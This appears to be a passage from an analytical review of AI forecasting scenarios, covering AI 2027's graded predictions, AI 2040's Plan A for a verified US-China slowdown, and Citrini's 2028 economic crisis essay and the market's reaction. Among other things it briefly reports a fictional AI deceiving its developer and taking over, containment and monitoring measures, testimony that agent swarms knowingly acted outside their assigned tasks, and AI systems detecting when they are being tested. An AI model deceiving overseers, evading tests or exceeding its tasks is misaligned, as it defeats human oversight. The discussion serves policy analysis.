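The main limit of self-grading is that the authors choose which predictions count, how to combine them and how to treat the vague ones. For uplift, they supplied both the forecast and the estimate of what happened. The exercise is still useful, because anyone can check revenue and benchmark scores, and a grade of 65% is not very flattering.

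There is less outside evidence. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, looked at a wider set of forecasts for the year's benchmarks. People who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But someone can expect fast benchmark progress without expecting human-level machine intelligence soon. Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, for example, disagree partly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards it, and accurate forecasts of test scores can't settle that disagreement.

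It is even weaker evidence about the later chapters, in which Agent-4 deceives OpenBrain and its successor takes over. Someone who expects fast progress and obedient AI would have made much the same predictions for 2025 as Kokotajlo did. If the year's results were equally likely on both views, they give no reason to prefer one. Slow progress would count against a takeover soon after 2027, since an AI has to be very capable to carry one out. But fast progress can't show that the AI will want to take over, because benchmarks don't measure what an AI wants. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

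## AI 2040: Plan A (2026): a scenario written to recommend a policy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026, after spending most of its time testing its own policy advice. It used a method it had proposed in October 2025 called "scenario scrutiny", which anyone can apply to a policy before it is adopted. People can grade a forecast once its dates have passed, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with their predictions for 2025, but they can grade a policy that way only after a government adopts it, when it may be too late to choose another.

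### Testing a policy by writing its story

To put a policy through scenario scrutiny, its supporters try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, including who acts first, how rivals respond and what happens after that. AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer discovers that the plan is less likely to work than it seemed or has side effects that its supporters don't admit. AI Futures Project told a reader that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves "significantly contrary to its incentives", though supporters can still argue that the actor will behave that way.

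*AI 2040* compares Plan A with several alternatives. One of them, Plan C, shows how writing a policy out as a story can expose a question the policy leaves open, in this case who would inspect whom. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted guide from a Japanese consultancy, summarises the story. The US president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. China insists on checking American compliance for itself, but the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, so the talks fail. The leading American company grudgingly pauses anyway. Its competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China. The pause ends, and the story continues as *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

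The weakness of the method is that the writers also decide what everyone does. In Plan C the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors, and in Plan A it admits them and the deal works. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages but is not a co-author this time, acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. The story can therefore test whether Plan A would work if the US government wanted it, but not whether the government would want it.

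A reader of the October post made this point more broadly, arguing that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can override whom and who complies without enforcement, so a story can succeed by giving someone authority that nobody has. Another reader thought incentives were a poor guide to American policy under Donald Trump because it often follows ego or whim. The reply was that the check tests plans and doesn't assume that governments are rational.

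Another weakness is that people who had already rejected Plans B, C and D wrote the chapters on them in *AI 2040*. A supporter of Plan C, for example, might have found a way around the quarrel over inspectors. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about further work, complains that nobody has publicly worked through other proposals in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and links to *Situational Awareness* and the White House's AI Action Plan among them.

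### The deal, from 2029 to 2040

In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the project, said he wanted the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China slows development to that pace.

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 US election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president proposes an end to the AI race, and China accepts. Its leaders share American worries about lost jobs and uncontrollable AI, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

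Neither government trusts the other, so they begin by counting AI computing power, which the scenario measures in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia AI chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases and sales, and so do their suppliers. Within a year the count covers every company with more than about 2,800. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and analysts search the records for gaps. By the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

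All new training stops during this first year. Companies can still run existing models for their customers, and both sides fit the data centres with devices that check whether anyone is training new models. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the more advanced monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. Most other countries join by the end of the year, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium.

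Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Regulators slow progress whenever they need to in order to have high confidence in safety.
- Companies make almost all AI research visible, although customers' use of the models stays private. Rivals and auditors can then look for hidden loyalties that someone may have trained into a model.
- Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best AI.
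- Progress comes from more computing power rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a method once it has leaked.

AI 2040 also describes a way to deter governments from leaving the deal, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that breaks the deal expects to lose its own chips, because each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily attack them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them rather than let the Americans have them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

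Under a shared and rising limit on capability, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. AI and robots do about 20% of labour that year, measured by economic value, and 85% in 2035. Growth this fast could start another arms race. In Alexander's example, the US economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two economies start at the same size, the American one is about nine times larger after ten years, since (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. The governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that they monitor together.

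In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. Regulators don't yet trust these systems, so safety depends on containing them. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, people monitor their written reasoning, and testers constantly try to break the defences. During the pause, the systems work on alignment.

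By 2040 researchers trust the best systems enough to give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. National leaders still run policy, but an AI in charge of the nuclear missiles would refuse an unjustified order to launch them. People can no longer shut down all the AI systems. Development then continues towards superintelligence.

### Which parts are advice and which are forecasts

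The announcement of *AI 2040* describes Plan A as what should happen, "not what will happen". The scenario itself recommends carrying out Plan A but predicts the effects that would follow. The inspections, the open research and the pause in 2035 are therefore advice, while the 50% growth and the success of the containment are forecasts of what would happen if governments took that advice. Nobody can check these forecasts unless governments carry out the plan.

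*AI 2040* also forecasts that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. In its timeline, AI research is fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervenes. According to Hamamoto, when work on the scenario began, Larsen thought there was a roughly even chance of progress at least that fast. Kokotajlo expects events to move somewhat faster than in the scenario.

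China's consent makes more sense as a forecast of how China would respond to an American offer than as a recommendation. The authors' rule makes it a recommendation because it is part of carrying out the plan, but the scenario is addressed to US policymakers, who can't carry out China's half. Alexander says the team spent more time on China's consent than on almost anything else, which suggests that they also saw it as a forecast.

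The year in the title is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander says the scenario moves to superintelligence soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems say they need that long.

### The odds

Lifland wrote the supplement that compares the plans, and Hamamoto reports its figures. The middle three columns give Lifland's medians, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the six authors.

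| Plan | From automated coder to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China, spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
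| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt indefinitely | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | included in "other" |

Readers can easily mix up these columns. Hamamoto's first version gave 42% as Plan A's chance of success, but the figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if someone attempts the plan. The chance that anyone adopts the plan is much lower, and all five authors consider Plan D the most likely path. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

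Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of adoption higher, at 5% to 20%, but their figure covers "Plan A (or something like it)", which is broader than the plan in the supplement. In July or later, Kokotajlo explained on Lawfare's podcast why he had revised his own estimate.

Plan A remains very dangerous by its authors' estimates. Lifland's 72% leaves a 28% chance of takeover by misaligned AI, and the individual authors' estimates run from 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A, a figure that may be lower because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Qubit's Hungarian article *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports the team's estimate of a 10% to 30% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction. That estimate doesn't assume that anyone adopts Plan A.

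Co-author Ryan Greenblatt had earlier used the same letters for a similar ranking in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E, which involved almost no safety effort. He defined those plans differently, so the higher risk in the newer work doesn't necessarily mean he has become more pessimistic.

Lifland expects Plan A to allow 100 billion H100-years of computing power for safety work, compared with 500,000 under Plan D, and a million researcher-years, compared with 200. Yet he thinks it would reduce the risk of takeover only from 75% to 28%. Either he thinks much of the risk would remain even after an enormous research effort, or he sees a substantial chance that the deal would fail before the research produced results.

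AI 2040 gives no numbers for Plan S in its comparison, but says it might be better than Plan A because a simple ban is harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. The authors prefer Plan A because they think a ban would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and researchers would have learned less about aligning advanced AI because they would have had none to study. Alexander cites the precedents of the START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades but have now expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The choice between A and S depends mostly on how long a deal with China could last and how hard alignment is, and the authors are unsure about both.

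### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

The sharpest political objection comes from Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He accepts that the American and Chinese governments could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but says this doesn't settle which of them keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. He thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, but that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment.

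Alexander expects China to agree because a tie suits the country that is behind, which supports Friedman. AI 2040's best answer is that the lead is worth little, because it doesn't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead or to slow down for safety. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people about this, around 40% of them from leading AI companies. The typical guess was that the first company to fully automate its research would be three months ahead and would give up one of those months for safety. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but many of these people know the companies from the inside. One month is also the shortest slowdown that counts as Plan C.

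An American president who agreed with those guesses would lose little by accepting a tie. But a president who feared a Chinese victory more than a loss of control, as Vance seemed to when he discussed *AI 2027*, would be giving up the country's main protection. Better verification can reassure a president that China isn't cheating, but it can't settle which danger is greater.

The rest of the world gets less from the deal. The United States would get 35% of the computing power and robots, China 20%, and all other countries 45%, most of which would go to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. Americans would also receive a "citizen's dividend" paid from fees on computing power and robots. In 2032 it is $45,000 for each adult, while people outside the United States get $1,200 on average. By 2035 the figures are about $1 million and $9,000, so the ratio grows from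 about 38 to more than 100. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't claim that it is fair. The gap could weaken the deal, because governments whose citizens get a hundredth of the American payment have less reason to report a hidden data centre.

The plan also postpones the argument over which values AI systems should have. Alexander expects countries either to give their AI systems their own values or to let companies and individuals choose. He expects the systems to settle conflicts by bargaining. A government that joined in 2029 would not know what the most powerful systems of 2040 would value, or how much its own share would count in the bargaining.

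A commenter under the announcement of *AI 2040* doubted that the US government would leave AI in private hands. The commenter argued that politicians will want to take over the companies if they believe superintelligence is coming and is this dangerous, and have no reason to make a deal with China if they don't. The commenter said the scenario left out a takeover, but Plan B merges the major American laboratories into one project under the president's ultimate control. Plan A does leave the companies private, so it is still fair to ask why a president with that much power over AI would stop at regulation.

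Semafor's *View* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. He and his co-authors give Plan A low odds, which suggests that they mostly agree with the criticism. Alexander still defends publishing it as a minimum standard for other proposals, and as a plan politicians could adopt if a crisis made them want one.

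A deal would also have to survive shifts in the balance of power between countries. A common difficulty, discussed on the blog Bayesian Investor, is that a rising country can't guarantee it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so a declining one may prefer to fight while it still can. Powerful AI might eventually enforce promises between states, but Bayesian Investor expects it to be weak at this when Plan A first needs it. In its early years, the deal would therefore depend on ordinary inspectors and on the threat to the data centres.

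### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Alexander says the team expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario's main text gives a lower hidden share, about 1%, half of which is expected to be found later.

In the scenario, 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's computing power, which implies a total of about 280 million. The hidden 1.5% would then be about 4.2 million. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's campuses had 2.5 million in late 2025. A commenter under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that OpenBrain used 4 × 10²⁸ operations to create Agent-5. At about a third of their top speed, 4.2 million H100s could do that many in roughly a year.

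The covert project wouldn't have a superintelligence after that year, because OpenBrain also needed chips to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers and their experiments. A secret project would have to spread its chips over many sites and could hardly buy more, while the legal projects would pull far ahead. In the scenario, world computing power reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 14,000 times the hidden stock. The estimate of more than a decade is plausible on these assumptions, but it depends on how much a small project can do with its chips, which better algorithms would increase.

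The commenter asked what would happen if the covert project rushed to develop a more brain-like AI architecture. Someone replied that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare, and that they would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. Plan A might increase some of that effort, since anyone could study the published research and billions of expert-level AI systems would eventually exist. But those systems would run in monitored data centres, and the Consortium would steer research away from new algorithms. The greater risk is that someone outside the monitored sites reads the public research and finds something the researchers missed.

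A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI 2040* noticed that Plan A also conflicts with security, because companies protect themselves from hackers by keeping their methods secret and the plan makes those methods public. Publication is also irreversible, since nobody can make a published method secret again. This is awkward for Plan A, which has reversibility as one of its four principles and prefers computing power to algorithms for that reason. Slower algorithmic progress would leave less to publish, and visible research makes it much harder to hide a dangerous training method. But the initial release of what the leading companies already know would be permanent and would come early, when governments had the least experience with the deal.

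Relying on chips creates a different danger. If the deal failed in 2034, the race would restart with more than 200 times the computing power that existed when it began. Automated researchers could run far more experiments, and an intelligence explosion could go much faster than under Plan D. The threat to destroy data centres is therefore essential to the plan, and it has to work in a crisis, when each government might hope to save its own chips and capture its rival's. Governments could instead limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve, which would leave less hardware to fight over but make any hidden chips more useful every year.

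### Whether the plan needs 50% growth

Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could realistically grow by 50% in a single year. Even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. Pethokoukis also doubts that people would accept the scenario's collapse in employment. In the current version, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

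Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of objections, thinks the authors are overly optimistic about the economy "but not crazy", and that the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller. That is true of the inspections and the pause, which don't depend on growth. The politics depend more on growth, because the dividend compensates people who lose their jobs and the promise of shared wealth gives other countries a reason to join. If AI replaced most workers but the economy grew by only 5% a year, a dividend of $1 million would be impossible.

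The authors also say that their figures are uncertain and come from their own economic model, and they have revised them. Alexander's launch post gave a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. In the current version, the dividend starts a year earlier at $45,000 and reaches about $1 million by 2035.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what happens if AI research never accelerates as the scenario expects. The restrictions would then delay useful inventions for no reason. Another reader answered that even ordinary AI could concentrate power or gradually leave people with little influence. Those problems are real, but they call for different remedies, and a year without any new training is a large sacrifice to make for them. Alexander concedes that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". A deal that let both countries review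 the rules on a set date, and relax them if progress had stalled, would partly answer the first reader's objection.

The most favourable critics have smaller complaints. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the advice, but calls the narrative something between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects the real future to be harder for people to understand. Zvi excuses the story's unlikely events because a future without any would be even less likely.

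### From a treaty to a Senate hearing

Zvi expected that most people who discussed Plan A would never read it. In his survey, he lists the five points he thinks will remain in the discussion: slow down AI, make a deal with China, monitor the world's computing power, threaten to destroy it if the deal fails, and expect events to move very fast anyway. Open research, one of the scenario's main principles, isn't on the list.

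In AI 2040, the international deal comes before serious domestic rules. A follow-up post on 5 August proposed regulation within the United States, and Hamamoto considers this the biggest shift in the team's thinking since July. The post says "it may be good to start with domestic regulation" and then try to extend it to other countries. It answers the worry about China by arguing that a slower American industry would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer strong American models to train their own on and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. This holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress, and a pause would also let China close some of the gap with its own research.

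The post offers four tentative options:

- a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable, including models that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers, perhaps 70%, and for transparent safety work, perhaps 25%
- a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
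- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce

With the example figures, the second option would leave 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including research on more capable models. The third would slow the feedback loop that drives an intelligence explosion, because a company would have to wait nine months before using each new model to help build the next. In *AI 2027*, it takes about nine months to get from an automated coder to superintelligence.

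A one-page summary for policymakers followed on 9 September. It recommends steps the government could take soon, including tracking computing power, enforcing existing export controls, hiring more AI experts and paying for research on verification. Most of these would help under several plans. For example, the government could use good records of who owns which chips to negotiate with China, regulate American companies or catch smugglers.

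On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, two years earlier than in the scenario. He described a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of about a thousand AI agents. He said the agents knew they were acting outside their assigned tasks and did so anyway. Automated research could involve swarms hundreds of times larger.

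He asked for much more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents with rogue swarms and had given it just six days on site. He also asked for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing that share to something like 10%.

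Plan A includes much stronger versions of both requests. More access for investigators would help the government and the public find out about failures, while Plan A would let foreign governments and rival companies see almost all AI research. Reducing research from 50% to 10% of computing power would be a fivefold cut, while Plan A begins by stopping all new training. The effect of a single cut would also fade as companies bought more chips. If computing power for research otherwise grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as the computing power used for the largest training runs, it would return to its old level in 14 to 18 months. Keeping the share at 10% would still leave research with a fifth of the computing power it would otherwise have, but it would not stop the growth.

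The testimony also shows why the authors might not want to wait for a treaty. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI systems increasingly detect when they are being tested, that their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and that they are getting better at hacking. Plan A's containment in 2035 depends on people being able to read that reasoning and on tests that show what a system can do. If companies give up readable reasoning before 2029, a deal would have to get them to restore it, which might make their models weaker.

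He did not mention China in his five-minute speech. Congress could act on both requests without China's consent, which makes them far more achievable than the scenario's deal. But neither would stop China from continuing, and the extra year or so they might provide is much shorter than the decade in Plan A. That year would be most useful if the government used it to work on the chip records and monitoring devices that any agreement with China would need.

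## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis (2026): an economic scenario and the market's reaction

In *AI 2040*, most people lose their jobs, but a government dividend prevents an economic collapse. Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) describes an AI boom without that dividend. Citrini is a small investment research firm run by James van Geelen, whom Fortune (2026) calls the top finance writer on the publishing platform Substack. He published the essay on Sunday 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, an investor who had suggested the idea. They wrote it as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000. The harm in the story comes from AI that does what its customers want, and no AI disobeys anyone.

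### From cheap software to bad mortgages

The crisis starts in business software. By mid-2026 a competent developer with a coding agent can copy the core of a mid-priced product in weeks, so customers threaten to build their own. One buyer gets a 30% discount from a seller who had expected to raise the price by 5%. Software firms charge per user, so a customer that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licences. The software firms respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI.

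In early 2027, AI agents on people's phones begin comparing prices around the clock. Companies that rely on customers' habit or inertia, such as delivery apps, insurers and estate agents, lose their margins. The agents also avoid card fees of 2% to 3% by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency.

Job losses then spread. In the essay's example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its former employees spend less, so other companies sell less and cut staff too, in a loop with "no natural brake". A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down wages in the jobs they move into. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

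Van Geelen and Shah don't fully support their claim that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. They say white-collar workers account for about 75% of that spending, so an average 2% of them would account for only 1.5% of it. A 3% to 4% cut would require the people who lose their jobs to be much richer than average, or those still employed to cut back out of fear. The scenario includes both, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

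The slump becomes a financial crisis through private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds had lent heavily to software companies. Zendesk, a customer-service software firm, defaults on $5 billion of these loans in 2027. The losses reach life insurers that the fund managers own, and markets crash that November. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and the memo questions whether $13 trillion of American mortgages is still safe.

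### A sketch of a policy

Citrini calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction". In a podcast interview, Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), van Geelen put its probability at 10% to 15% and said he wanted to show investors how things could go wrong. Even that estimate is fairly bold. If the story has five main steps (software, shopping agents, jobs, spending and credit), each must be about 63% to 68% likely, given the ones before it, for the whole scenario to be that probable.

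In the story, politicians argue over two proposals. The "Transition Economy Act" would pay displaced workers, funded by government borrowing and a tax on the computing power that runs AI. The "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a share of the returns from AI, paid out to households. The essay gives no tax rate or payment amount for either proposal and doesn't recommend them. At the end, van Geelen and Shah drop the fiction and say only that society still has time to be "proactive".

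Two days after publication, Shah went further and said governments should consider taxing incremental or windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). This recommendation differs from the story's tax on computing power, which makes each use of AI more expensive and so slows the replacement of workers. A windfall tax takes a share of the profits afterwards. If competition forced companies to pass most of their savings on to customers, there would be few windfall profits to tax.

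### Monday 23 February

Shares in many of the companies named in the essay fell sharply on the first trading day after publication. The index figures below come from a blog's market report, *Feb 23 2026* (juliachencoding, 2026). The other figures come from The Edge Singapore, SiliconANGLE (2026), Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* and Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026).

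| Index or share | Change | Does the essay name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.7% | No |
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | Yes |
| American Express | −7.2% | Yes |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Yes |
| KKR, Blackstone | −6% or worse | Yes |
| Uber, Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, Apollo | −4% or worse | Yes |
| IBM | −13% | No |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler | worse than −9% | No |
| Walmart | +2.3% | No |

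The essay doesn't mention the companies whose shares fell most. IBM had its worst day since October 2000 after Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The announcement came at midday, according to Latest News Todays' *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street*. IBM is one of only 30 companies in the Dow, so its fall pulled the index down.

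Investors had other worries too. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, he had replaced them with a 15% global tariff, and the European Parliament had paused its approval of a trade deal. Investors had also feared AI for weeks. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*, described a sell-off a week before the essay appeared. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday morning and briefly rose, although the essay had been public since Sunday.

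### What an event study would need

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Economists would test that with an event study, which compares a share's return with what it would normally have been, given the market that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

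Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average drift. Researchers estimate both from earlier months. Suppose DoorDash has a β of 1.5 and an α of about zero. The S&P 500 fell 1.04%, so DoorDash would normally have fallen about 1.6%, which leaves an abnormal fall of about 5%. To attribute that 5% to the essay, a researcher would also need:

- minute-by-minute prices and a record of when the essay spread, to separate it from Anthropic's midday announcement
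- comparison companies that were equally exposed to AI but absent from the essay
- an adjustment for the sell-off already under way
- a test that allows for related shares falling together, since ten of them on one day provide much less evidence than ten separate events
- prices from the following weeks, to see whether the falls lasted

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, offer a model for the comparison group. They compared the returns of companies whose workforces were more and less exposed to generative AI. But news about one company can also move its rivals' share prices, and such spillovers can distort estimates of abnormal returns (Brattle, *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, 2026). If frightened readers also sold shares in companies that the essay didn't name, the comparison would understate the essay's effect.

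As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an event study of the essay. The best evidence that it affected share prices is the pattern of falls among the companies it named. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith doubts that analysts who follow Visa had never considered AI before a blogger mentioned it. He suspects that traders got scared and "coordinated their panic-selling" on the companies in the text.

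But van Geelen told Odd Lots that he wrote the piece to explain why software and financial technology shares were already falling while bonds rose. Many of the companies he named were therefore likely to do badly on any day when investors worried about AI. Press reports from the day can't settle whether the piece moved their shares either. *Track or Follow?* (2026), a study of trading on web news, found that the news mostly matched earlier price moves.

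### Where economists think the chain breaks

The early links got a mixed reception. Smith points out that programmers could always have copied DoorDash's app, and that its profits come from arriving first and building a network of users. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* reports Shah's answer that agents can check every rival with almost no effort, which makes the network less of an advantage. That LessWrong essay largely accepts this but rejects the argument about cards, because a card company's fee covers several services, while a stablecoin only moves the money.

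The software argument may not depend on very capable AI. A Big Tech employee who commented under Citrini's essay thought it exaggerated what coding tools could do, but noted that a customer only has to convince the salesperson that the customer might build its own version of the software. Van Geelen made a similar point on Odd Lots.

The sharpest dispute is over whether AI would reduce total demand. In the essay's example, staff lose $30 million in pay, half of which goes to AI suppliers and half of which becomes profit or lower prices. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that lower prices leave other people with more to spend, so disrupting part of the economy needn't reduce total demand. Barro suggests they might spend it on better holidays or renovating a house, which would create jobs elsewhere.

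The answer depends on how much of the money its new owners spend. Suppose the staff would have spent $27 million of their lost pay. If the suppliers, shareholders and customers spend or invest only $20 million of it that year, demand falls by $7 million. If the suppliers put all their revenue into data centres and the others spend most of their share, demand may not fall at all. In *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities concedes that owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. But he argues that a lasting collapse would also require negligible investment, no government response, near-total replacement of labour, faster adoption and unlimited computing power.

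Flight adds that the scenario breaks an accounting rule. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if measured output rises, at least one of these must rise too. This is a good objection to what the essay calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. It doesn't rule out the later recession, because real GDP is falling by then, but as Smith complains, van Geelen and Shah have no explicit model of why it falls. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), found very little "sound macroeconomic reasoning" in the scenario.

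The best defence of "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is its argument about debt. Krugman can see AI causing a recession only if the people and companies it hurts owe so much that they cut spending by more than the winners increase it, and he sees no evidence of this. The second half of the essay describes that situation, but it shows only that the debts are large, not that they are large enough to cause such a cut in spending.

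Falling prices would help most households but not necessarily these borrowers. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* predicts that competition would cut the cost of AI that replaces $100 of labour to $7 and then to 70 cents, so a smaller salary would buy more. But mortgage payments don't fall with prices, so the product manager whose earnings dropped from $180,000 to $45,000 would still owe what she borrowed on her old salary.

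Flight's other main objection is to the speed. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. In early 2026, survey data from the St Louis Fed showed daily use of AI at work holding steady. Rapid automation would also raise the demand for computing power and its price, and companies would keep workers wherever AI cost more than they did.

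Van Geelen replied on Odd Lots that S-curves may be a poor guide because AI agents arrive inside products people already use and each task keeps getting cheaper. He also said the financial system might be unprepared even if the transition took five to seven years. That claim is more plausible than the essay's, but it replaces the two-year timetable with one that would give lenders and governments much longer to adjust.

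### The scenario's early dates

Most of the essay's checkable events fall in October 2026 or later.

| Event | Date in the scenario | Position |
|---|---|---|
| First wave of layoffs because of AI | early 2026 | Little sign of it in data from early 2026 |
| S&P 500 near 8,000 | October 2026 | Needed a 17% rise from 23 February |
| ServiceNow's growth slows to 14%; it cuts 15% of staff | October 2026 | Due with its third-quarter results |
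| US job openings fall below 5.5 million | October 2026 | Open until the October figures appear |
| Median American uses 400,000 tokens a day | March 2027 | Open |

When the essay appeared, unemployment was about 4.3% and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, by Flight's figures. Smith has also written that AI had not yet had a detectable negative effect on the job market. In April, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) described early signs that investors were moving away from the view that AI would displace workers and worrying more about a shortage of computing power.

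These figures count against the scenario's layoffs in early 2026, but they can't rule out a slump in 2027. The job-openings claim is a better test. The essay gives about 1.7 unemployed people per opening, so 5.5 million openings imply roughly 9.4 million unemployed, or about 5.5% of a labour force of around 170 million. Later evidence is harder to interpret because, in the scenario, high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters before the damage shows in the data.

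### What a fall in prices can show

Even if an event study traced DoorDash's fall to the essay, it wouldn't show that investors believed the scenario. Suppose the company would lose half its value if the scenario came true, and a reader raises its probability from 2% to 12%. That reader should pay about 5% less for the shares, while still thinking there is an 88% chance that the scenario won't happen.

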